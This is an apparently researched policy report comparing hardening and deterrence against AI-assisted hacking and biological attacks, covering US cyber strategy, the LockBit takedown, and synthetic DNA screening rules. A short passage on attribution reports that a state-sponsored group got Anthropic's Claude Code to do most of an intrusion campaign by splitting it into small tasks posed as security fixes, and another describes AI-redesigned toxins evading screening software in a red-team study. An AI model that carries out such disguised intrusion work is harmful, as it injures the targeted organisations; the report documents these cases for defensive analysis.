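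For open-source software, there may be no company to charge. The PHP Foundation's director told Reuters in October that it had one full-time staff member. Whittaker notes that it receives more and more bug reports while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay for their share of its use.

In a letter, Senators Cantwell and Rounds call for AI defence tools to reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as the largest technology companies. They propose a national challenge to shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it, with independent measurement of the results. This time is the right thing to measure, because the number of flaws found could be high even if no hospital had installed a fix. The letter doesn't estimate the plan's cost.

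### The US Cyber Strategy

The first of six parts in the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (March 2026) is "Shape Adversary Behavior". Its reasoning is that ordinary citizens and companies shouldn't have to fend off foreign intelligence services and organised criminals alone, so the government will go after attackers before they break in. The government plans to run its own hacking operations, destroy criminals' infrastructure, and deny them places to hide and ways to cash out. It also wants to reward private companies for helping to disrupt attackers' networks.

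Only part of this is deterrence. In the formula, prison and sanctions raise q and S. Destroying a gang's servers raises c and lowers p, and blocking its payments lowers B, so both work even on people who don't fear prison. Hardening comes fourth in the strategy, with promises to secure the electricity grid, water utilities and hospitals and to help them recover quickly. The order is weak evidence of priorities, since the document has no budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that all six parts of the strategy mirror earlier government policy.

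In *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), a collection of reactions to the American strategy from the British defence think tank RUSI, James Lewis complains that the strategy doesn't make any agency responsible for carrying it out. He thinks private efforts to disrupt attackers might work against criminals but not against states. Conrad Prince finds the American strategy clearer and more urgent than Britain's 130-page one. He thinks Britain's is right to put resilience first but has often been weak at countering attackers.

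The sharpest criticism concerns cuts to CISA. *Resilience Without Capacity* (Humpal, Noyes and Valentine, 2026) supports much of the strategy, including its use of offensive operations, and argues that a country which recovers quickly is harder to coerce, a form of deterrence by denial. But it points out that the government has cut CISA's workforce by about a third. The 2026 budget cut nearly $500 million and more than 1,000 positions, and the administration has proposed cutting over $700 million more in 2027. The administration also stopped funding two centres that shared warnings about attacks with states, local governments and election officials.

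Humpal and colleagues concede that CISA had taken on too many tasks and needed reform. Some help may also come from an executive order issued with the strategy, which promises more support for state and local governments, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026). Still, CISA is missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, think this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

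The critics of the cuts to CISA have the better argument, because a county water utility often can't replace a government warning service with a private one, as a large bank can. The harm from the cuts is harder to establish, because attacks were already rising and nobody can observe how many a larger CISA would have prevented.

### What happened to LockBit

The best evidence on whether police can stop profit-seeking hackers comes from LockBit, once the most active ransomware group. A core team wrote the software and ran the website, while affiliates broke into companies and usually kept about 80% of each ransom. American prosecutors attribute more than 2,500 victims and at least $500 million in ransom payments to the group.

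In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from other countries took over LockBit's website and seized 34 servers. They used the site to publish information about the gang, imitating the style of its threats to victims. Within days, police had arrested two people, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. In May the United States charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running the group and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Britain, Australia and the United States also sanctioned him.

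LockBit had a new website within a week, but it didn't fully recover. The National Crime Agency reported that active affiliates fell from 194 to 69 and that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain fell by 73%. The agency was judging its own work, and these figures don't show where the other affiliates went. Some joined rivals such as RansomHub, which became one of the most active groups later that year.

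The totals for all groups are more informative. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware payments fell 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Yet gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, so police action had not obviously reduced the number of attacks.

Police may have helped reduce the payments. They found that LockBit had kept stolen data after victims paid to have it deleted, which gave later victims a reason not to pay. The FBI also obtained more than 7,000 keys that could unlock victims' files. But more companies had good backups by then. As with the aircraft hijackings of the early 1970s, too much changed at once to say how much each measure contributed.

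Sanctions reduce B in another way, because an American company can break the law by paying a sanctioned gang. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian group Evil Corp in December 2019. The group then kept renaming its ransomware, and the security company Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to the group had started using LockBit ransomware. This made it harder for victims to tell whom they were paying. Governments now also target the services that move the money. In October 2026, for example, Britain sanctioned the payment company Cryptomus over Russian money laundering.

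One takedown may have pushed attackers towards hospitals. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the ransomware group ALPHV, or BlackCat, and the group's administrator responded by telling affiliates that they could attack hospitals. Over the next two months, health organisations were the most common victims listed on its website. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, and its parent company paid a ransom of $22 million. Some of those attacks might have happened anyway, but American agencies thought the administrator's message had probably caused the change in targets. If so, the takedown led to malign displacement. Hospitals would have been safer if someone had warned them and helped them prepare before the operation.

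### Attribution and safe havens

Khoroshev's case shows that attribution can succeed without leading to an arrest. Investigators believe they have identified him, but he is thought to live in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. He can't safely travel to much of the world or use American banks. Those restrictions matter to a rich man, but they are mild compared with prison.

Whether a country shelters hackers depends on politics. In January 2022, Russian security services arrested members of the ransomware group REvil at the request of the United States, but this cooperation ended soon afterwards when Russia invaded Ukraine. Many ransomware programs check a computer's language settings and stop if the language is Russian, probably because their operators know that Russian authorities tolerate attacks only on foreigners.

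To work out who carried out an attack, investigators compare its code, servers, timing and targets with those of earlier attacks. Governments can also use intercepted messages or informants. But attackers can plant false clues. In 2018, for example, the Russian hackers who disrupted the Winter Olympics made their software resemble North Korea's.

AI may weaken some of these clues. If dozens of groups use ARTEX, its traces reveal little about which group is behind an attack. The FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the recent attacks, but Constantin notes that cloud companies reassign addresses, so one of them may now belong to an innocent customer. A private company that attacked those addresses could easily hit the wrong target. This risk is one reason Humpal and colleagues object to rewarding companies for disrupting attackers. They want the government to approve and supervise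 each operation.

AI companies can also help identify attackers, though not attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Just Security, the hackers split the work into small tasks and got the model to do them by presenting them as help with fixing security problems. The model did 80–90% of the work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

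Gekker and colleagues write that the United States generally identifies who is behind major attacks but finds it harder to offer publicly credible proof, so the accused state can deny responsibility with some plausibility.

### Why constant hacking is hard to deter

Deterring a war is in one respect easier than deterring hacking, because an invasion is rare and obvious. The defender can threaten an enormous response to a single event, and the attacker can be almost sure that the defender will notice. State hackers break into foreign networks every day, and hardly any single intrusion seems worth a major confrontation.

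Suppose a state carries out 1,000 intrusions a year and gains $1 million from each after its costs. If the victim can prove and punish ten of them, q in the formula is 1%, so each punishment has to cost the attacker more than $100 million to make hacking unprofitable. Sanctions on a few officers who never go abroad cost it far less. A punishment that severe might start a much larger conflict, and the hackers' government knows that the victim wants to avoid one.

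Since 2018 American policy has therefore relied partly on "persistent engagement", in which American hackers continually disrupt foreign ones to gain an advantage, whether or not the other side changes its mind. In the RUSI collection, Erica Lonergan finds both deterrence and disruption in the 2026 strategy. Its heading about shaping behaviour implies that threats can work, but much of the text under it is about defeating attackers by force. She thinks the strategy leaves the role of deterrence as confused as before.

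China's behaviour in the mid-2010s suggests that pressure can sometimes lead a state to hack less. The United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September the two governments agreed not to steal commercial secrets for their companies' benefit. The security company FireEye counted over 60 intrusions by Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and China was also reorganising its military hackers. The remaining hackers may have become harder to detect, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

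Deterrence may be more useful for protecting a few especially valuable targets. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues proposed a national AI deterrence strategy to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI systems. It would include a detailed, largely secret internal plan and a shorter, deliberately less specific public statement. The plan would set different levels of response for different acts, such as stealing a model or sabotaging a data centre. No government office is currently responsible for producing it.

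Gekker and colleagues argue that private ownership of the most advanced models makes the American position ambiguous, so a foreign government may reasonably expect an attack on an AI company to have few consequences. A public commitment could change that expectation. It also avoids part of the problem of constant hacking, because the theft of a leading model would be rare and serious. But states have long spied on each other for advantage and seldom punish it heavily, and a company may not notice that someone has copied its model.

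They don't expect perfect deterrence and would count a partial reduction in attacks as a success. That seems a reasonable aim for AI companies. The proposal doesn't cover hospitals or water utilities, which would still depend on hardening and on whatever general threats the government makes against attackers.

### Do the two compete?

Hardening and deterrence can compete for money. CISA's budget was cut in the same year that a budget law gave $1 billion to offensive hacking operations for the US military's Indo-Pacific command. This doesn't prove that the cuts funded the operations, since the money comes from separate parts of the budget and the administration had other complaints about CISA. But a government that wanted both could have used about half of that $1 billion to keep the agency's staff in the first year.

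Competition between hardening and deterrence for skilled people may be harder to solve. The specialists who can analyze a gang's software to identify its author could instead be helping a hospital remove it, and governments already struggle to match technology companies' salaries. Installing updates and checking backups relies less on these specialists, because the work needs ordinary technicians in thousands of places.

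Hardening targets and deterring attackers sometimes require conflicting uses of the same information. America's National Security Agency knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years and used it for spying instead of telling Microsoft. The agency warned the company only after someone had stolen its hacking tools. In July 2021 the FBI obtained a key that could have unlocked the files of businesses attacked by REvil through the software company Kaseya. It withheld the key for almost three weeks to avoid alerting the gang before a planned operation. The operation never took place because REvil went offline on its own first.

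Incident reports usually help with both hardening and deterrence. When a hospital reports an attack, other hospitals learn which flaw to fix first, and investigators get the addresses and cryptocurrency accounts they need to trace the attacker. Reports also let governments measure whether anything is working. Japan's surge was visible within weeks only because companies there have to report incidents.

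A 2022 American law requires CISA to write rules under which infrastructure operators must report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. This adds work for an agency that has lost a third of its staff. The FBI's cyber strategy also includes making incidents easier to report. Fast reporting helps both to protect other targets and to catch attackers. After three months, a warning is little help to the next hospital, and the attacker may have abandoned the servers used in the attack.

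Companies hesitate to report attacks because customers may sue them or regulators may fine them. In November the White House's task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The law that protects American companies when they share information about threats with each other and with the government is due to expire in December 2026, and Congress already let it lapse in 2025. Renewing it would cost much less than a larger CISA or a new hacking operation, and both would work better with the information companies share.

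## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The main physical safeguard against AI-assisted biological attacks relies on the companies that make DNA to order, which can check each order and the customer's identity before shipping the DNA. It requires less of the people it protects than a software fix does, because a fix protects a hospital only after the hospital's staff install it.

Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company or laboratory builds chemically from a written sequence instead of taking it from a living thing. Scientists use it for many purposes, including developing vaccines and cancer treatments. But a virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the codes of many dangerous viruses are public. Stewart points out in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that only two secure sites hold natural smallpox, but its genome is freely available online.

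In 2002, scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA, the first virus made this way, for $300,000. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a roadmap from the American think tank IFP, the materials would now cost less than $1,000. The materials are useless without laboratory skill, and AI matters here largely because it might supply some of that skill.

### Why suppliers are a chokepoint

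Staff at Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds DNA screening, wrote the roadmap, so they are not neutral about the value of screening. But they and outside researchers spent several months assessing more than 200 other points where a defender could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Unlike a pipette purchase, a DNA order can reveal something about the buyer's plans, because it includes a sequence as well as a name. They also argue that almost every way of engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and that few laboratories could make good gene-length DNA themselves.

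IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. Supply is spread across far more companies than it was for the methamphetamine ingredient in 1995, when closing one company helped to cause a national shortage. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader count of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

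### How a supplier checks an order

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers usually screen orders. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and flags close matches for review. The supplier also checks that the customer is real, the institution is legitimate and the stated research makes sense. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and report it to the authorities.

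The customer check is essential because nearly every alarm is false. As a hypothetical example, suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from an attacker, and its software flags 97% of dangerous orders and 1% of harmless ones. The software will probably flag the attacker's order, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The customer check helps staff tell them apart because an honest customer, such as a vaccine laboratory ordering part of a virus, can easily explain the order.

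Real attempts are probably even rarer than that. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Because attempts are so rare, nobody can measure how many attacks screening has prevented, although researchers could do this for car thefts.

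Suppliers have little commercial reason to screen. Free software can check the sequences, but having a person check the customer costs $14.04, according to a study that IFP cites. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the check adds 7% to 20% to the cost when a new customer places a single order. With AI assistance the check costs $1.18, which adds less than 2%, and the results were at least as accurate in the study. Even then, a supplier that screens pays the whole cost, while the benefit goes to everyone who might have caught a disease made from the DNA.

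Some large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since they formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an article by a supplier in The Scientist, calls this arrangement useful but "largely an honor system".

### How much AI helps

In the largest randomised trial so far, an organisation called Active Site recruited 153 people with no experience of biology for eight weeks of laboratory work and gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help them complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus from scratch. But the group with AI did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, according to IFP, whose contributors at Sentinel Bio helped pay for the trial.

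If AI made no difference and the tasks were independent, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 7,000 trials. The same people worked on many of the tasks, so the tasks were not independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure implies. It still suggests that AI helped a little with most steps, but that these small gains were not enough for novices to complete the whole job.

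A trial like this takes many months, so it always describes old models, and AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025. The roadmap predicts that this will probably be the last such trial to find no substantial effect. In November 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) said that many current screening procedures may be inadequate against the newest AI agents without further updates. It cited pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, among other work.

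AI can also help experts. In 2025 researchers used an AI model to design working viruses that infect only bacteria, some of them different enough from any known virus to count as new species. This ability worries the makers of screening software because their databases list known dangers.

### Tests of the software

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team produced about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including the poison ricin, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the software that DNA suppliers use. It worked only on computers and made no proteins.

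The screening software flagged nearly all of the proteins in their original forms but did much worse on the AI-generated versions. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story from *Science*. For ricin-like designs, the worst miss rate was 100%, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

The team kept this secret while the software's makers wrote a fix, much as the people who reported the PHP flaws did. The work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The updated tools detected an average of 97% of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function, according to Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the *Science* paper.

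Comparing the 25% and 97% detection rates doesn't show how much the fix helped, because the first figure comes from the worst tool and the second is an average across several. The remaining 3% is not an attacker's chance of success, since the supplier still checks the customer and many of the designs might not work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, used harmless proteins to test in a laboratory whether such designs work. They found that the AI design tools of the time could not reliably keep a protein working while avoiding detection, and that checking the designs took a lot of time, skill and money.

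A harder test in July 2026 was also fairly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that two of the four updated tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Several team members work for companies that sell DNA or screening software, and outsiders have to apply for the data because it could help an attacker.

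The same team warns that today's tools would stop working if AI design improved enough. The tools that would replace them would predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has shown it can put a hidden watermark in proteins that its AI designs. A watermark could help suppliers and investigators, but only if the attacker uses a tool that adds one.

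For now, the bigger weakness is suppliers that don't screen properly, since better software doesn't help if they don't use it. A 2025 study suggested that many had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Other experts disputed its methods, but the roadmap mentions three unpublished studies that support the general conclusion.

### The American policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its close relative RNA.) It replaces a 2024 framework that also required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but let suppliers vouch for themselves. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main rules:

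- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- Suppliers must put orders through screening that NIST, the standards agency, has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker.
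- New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST will set conditions for limited offline use.
- Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes effect in stages and will be fully in force in October 2027.

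This penalty deters universities rather than terrorists. It should work well because universities depend on federal grants and auditors can read their invoices. Their purchases then give suppliers a reason to screen, which hardens the supply chain against attackers. The reports to the FBI also make attackers easier to catch.

Reaction from biosecurity experts was mostly favourable, with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*. But Endy notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST can't afford to test suppliers, the new system could end up much like the old voluntary one.

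### What the policy leaves out

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are outside the policy. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That share is a poor measure of the gap, because attackers are not a random sample of researchers. The gap depends on whether suppliers screen everybody. A company with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to do so, but the policy doesn't require it to, and NTI points out that a company with only privately funded customers has little reason to bear the cost.

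Foreign suppliers need to comply only if they want federally funded American customers, but many do. IFP mentions a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed it to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) say American buyers account for 30–40% of global synthetic DNA purchases. They think US rules covering the whole market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. But covering half of all orders doesn't halve the risk, because an attacker can choose a supplier the rules don't reach.

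Benchtop synthesisers already in laboratories are another gap, since the rules apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not oblige them to. There are not many of these machines yet, so the gap can still be closed cheaply. Car makers faced the same problem with immobilisers, which proved slow and expensive to fit to cars already on the road. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

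Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and neglects other sources of dangerous pathogens. Her objection applies to chokepoints in general, since methamphetamine controls also failed when producers had another source. The roadmap partly supports her view and describes live pathogens as a chokepoint of comparable importance. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme to secure both live pathogens and laboratories that do biological work for hire.

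### Bills in Congress and plans abroad

A later president could revise or cancel NSTM-6, and only Congress can extend it to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and is still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

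NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. NTI's version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, and would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies signed an open letter in June calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies also have a commercial interest in a law, because it would impose the same costs on rivals that don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench large companies, which find it easier to comply. Cheap customer checks and free software would reduce that risk.

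The UK published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and its government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. A cost-benefit analysis cited by IFP found that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits, for a net gain of £150 million a year. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year. They depend on a guess about how likely someone is to cause a pandemic with synthetic DNA. If the true risk is less than about 29% of the one assumed, screening would cost more than it saves.

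The European Commission proposed a stricter law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. It would require all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. A similar proposal in New Zealand has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. China has more suppliers than any other country but no national rule, though some of its largest companies, including BGI, have joined the international consortium and say they screen.

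### Keeping attackers guessing

The roadmap sets four conditions for success by 2030. More than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. DNA should stay cheap and easy to get for honest customers. The last condition is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker can't easily find out which suppliers are lax.

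A simple calculation shows why ambiguity matters so much. Let k be the share of suppliers that screen, e the share of dangerous orders they catch, and r the chance that a refusal ends the plot, because the attacker gives up or the police step in. An attacker who chooses suppliers at random, and tries again after a refusal that doesn't end the plot, eventually gets the DNA with probability

(1 − k·e) ÷ (1 − k·e + k·e·r)

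With e at 90% and r at 50%, both invented, the results are:

| Suppliers that screen | Attacker can't tell which ones screen | Attacker knows which ones screen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 100% | 18% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 20% to 80% halves attackers' chance of success if they don't know which DNA providers are lax, but has no effect if they do. IFP reports a similar pattern from a more detailed model, in which patchy screening has almost no value and the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50–60%.

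The attacker's chance of success also depends heavily on how often a refusal ends the plot. At 80% coverage, that chance is 80% if a refusal ends the plot one time in ten, and 30% if it does nine times in ten. Screening without reports to the police is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the detection rates. Going from 80% to 100% coverage cuts the attacker's chance by 26 percentage points, more than any earlier step of the same size, so it is worth going beyond 80% unless the remaining companies are very hard to reach.

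DNA screening needs 80% coverage because someone planning a biological attack may place only a few orders. The roadmap's comparison with LoJack, a hidden car tracker, is therefore too optimistic. LoJack reduced theft in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. It could work because, even at 2% coverage, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a tracker.

Reaching 80% coverage will be difficult. If every supplier of gene-length DNA in the United States, the EU and China screened orders, coverage would be 69%, so about a third of suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen. The United States and the EU alone would provide only 36%. The plan therefore depends on Chinese companies screening voluntarily, at least until China has its own rule.

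Regulation also makes it hard to keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen. The roadmap warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers could use them to avoid those suppliers. Yet under NSTM-6 the US health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Universities can't follow the rules without knowing which companies qualify, and thousands of institutions could hardly keep the list secret. Attackers will still face some uncertainty, because a company that is not on the list may also screen. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict, since the list would then reveal little.

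The three studies of lax suppliers remain unpublished, partly to preserve ambiguity, so the public can't check them or put pressure on the companies that failed.

### Tracing a biological attack

Biological attackers are difficult to punish because investigators may not realise there has been an attack. In 1984 a religious sect in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers until the sect's leader accused some of his followers a year later. Infectious diseases make investigation harder still, because people fall ill days after exposure and may have travelled by then. Governments and scientists still disagree about how the COVID-19 pandemic began.

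Even an obvious attack can take years to solve. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist, then concluded that another, Bruce Ivins, was responsible. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

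Order records would give investigators a lead, which is one reason for the eight-year rule in NSTM-6. A refused order is even more useful, because the police learn about the customer before anyone is hurt. Investigators can identify a person far more easily from an order form than from an epidemic, though an attacker may have given a false name.

DNA screening does little against states, which can make their own DNA, but states also have the most to fear from punishment. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies have said publicly since 2021 that North Korea has developed biological weapons. A state that used such weapons could face war, and an infectious disease might spread to its own people. Because a biological attack would be much rarer and more serious than everyday hacking, a threat of massive retaliation would be believable, so even a modest chance of attribution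 could deter a government.

Prison is a real threat to a scientist with a grievance or an extortionist, because both have something to lose. Punishment has the least effect on someone who expects to die, or on a sect that believes the world is about to end. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier tried to spread anthrax in the city and failed so completely that nobody noticed an attack. Its members had money and scientific training but lacked the necessary skill. AI help with laboratory work is most dangerous in the hands of people like these.

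### Deterrence by resilience

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, President Biden's homeland security adviser, led a Harvard project on this problem. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving many more people abilities that only states used to have, and that this undermines deterrence by both punishment and denial. Their plan includes DNA screening as well as disease monitoring, attribution, emergency response and stronger medical supply chains.

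The idea behind the title is that an attack looks less attractive if the victims will detect it early, treat the sick and recover quickly. This differs from deterrence by denial, because the attack itself may work. In the formula, resilience lowers B. Halving the harm an attacker can expect to do reduces p·B as much as halving the chance of success.

How much that deters depends on what the attacker wants. A state hoping to cripple a rival's army gains little if the soldiers are back on duty in a week. A terrorist who wants fear and publicity might get both from an attack that kills ten people instead of 10,000, so B hardly falls. Defences also deter only attackers who believe they work. Governments should therefore publicise how well prepared they are, while saying as little as possible about which DNA suppliers are lax.

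Preparations can also shift attackers from one method to another, as metal detectors may have done. A vaccine stockpile protects against one disease, so an attacker could choose another. Measures that work against many diseases, such as early detection, protective equipment and spare hospital capacity, are harder to get around. The strongest argument for all these preparations is that they would save lives even if they deterred nobody.

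### Should vaccines and hospitals get the money instead?

Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but calls it only one tool among many, and wants more resources for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These defences work whether a disease comes from an animal, an accident or an attacker, and whether the attacker is a novice or a state. Screening helps only against people who need to buy DNA, and there may be very few of them, while natural pandemics are certain to happen again.

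According to the roadmap, vaccines, treatments and protective equipment are indeed the long-term solution, but they take years. The COVID-19 vaccination campaign was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Screening could delay attackers in the meantime, as the 1995 shortage delayed methamphetamine producers.

The two sides are competing for little money. According to the roadmap, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on DNA screening, and the British estimate implies a cost of around £60 million a year. Moving all of that into hospitals would barely change what they can do. Gronvall is probably right that most new biosecurity spending should go to preparedness, but the rest could easily pay for screening.

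Monrad and colleagues write that screening could become less robust than they had hoped as AI and laboratory methods advance, and that they are prepared to move their money elsewhere if it does. If screening weakens before better vaccines and detection systems are ready, the delay it provided will have been only as useful as the defenses governments built during it.

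## How to divide effort between hardening and deterrence

A government that pays for DNA screening has less to spend on detectives, hospital software and everything else that might reduce AI misuse. Comparing the seven cases can help it choose, because the comparison makes it easier to see when hardening and deterrence each work. The cases differ too much, though, for a figure from one to apply directly to another.

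| Case | Main attackers | Easiest substitute | Displacement seen | Effect of punishment | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car immobilisers | Joyriders, professional thieves | An older car | Thefts of older cars rose by about 30% | Hidden trackers led to arrests and cut theft across whole cities | At least ten years |
| DDoS-for-hire websites | Gamers and teenagers | Another booter | Some customers moved, but most did not follow their old site | Arrests and seizures cut attacks, while sentences had no consistent effect | 3 to 13 weeks |
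| Methamphetamine ingredients | Home producers, trafficking groups | Other ingredients, or production in Mexico | Imports cancelled 62–83% of the expected price rise | Not measured separately | Usually 4 months to 2 years |
| Airport metal detectors | People who wanted to reach Cuba, some terrorists | None for the first group, kidnapping or assassination for the second | Other terrorist attacks rose, for unclear reasons | Some effect on hijackings to Cuba, none detected on terrorists | Years, with a resurgence in 1980–83 |
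| Access to AI models | Novices, criminals, states | An open-weight model | Likely, but nobody has measured it | Unknown | About 3 to 7 months, until open-weight models catch up |
| Software and infrastructure | Ransomware gangs, states | Another unprotected organisation | LockBit's affiliates joined rivals | LockBit shrank, but gangs listed more victims overall | A fix lasts, but new flaws keep appearing |
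| Synthetic DNA | Very few known attempts | A supplier that doesn't screen | Unknown | Unknown | Too early to tell |

The gains lasted longest where the alternatives were poor or becoming scarce, as cars without immobilisers were. The evidence in the last three rows is much weaker. The gain from restricting AI models could end even before open-weight models catch up. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) finds that attackers routinely invent new ways past the safeguards. It also cites some evidence that getting past them is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them.

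### When hardening gives a net gain

If a measure stops 100 attacks and 70 reappear elsewhere, it still reduces total harm unless the average replacement causes at least 43% more harm than the original.

Hardening works best when attackers' alternatives are difficult or gain them little. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes how Australian banks greatly improved their security and had fewer robberies, with no sign that robbers turned to corner shops, petrol stations, betting shops or motels, which presumably had much less cash. The center adds that professional robbers don't need a fixed income from crime and can adjust to earning less, as other people do.

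Wide coverage matters most when attackers can see which targets are unprotected, as they might with DNA suppliers. Hidden protection, such as LoJack trackers in cars, can work with much less coverage.

Hardening also does more good when casual attackers cause much of the harm, since they often give up when an attack becomes harder. Their share of the harm matters more than their number, because a single reseller can order most of the attacks from a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service).

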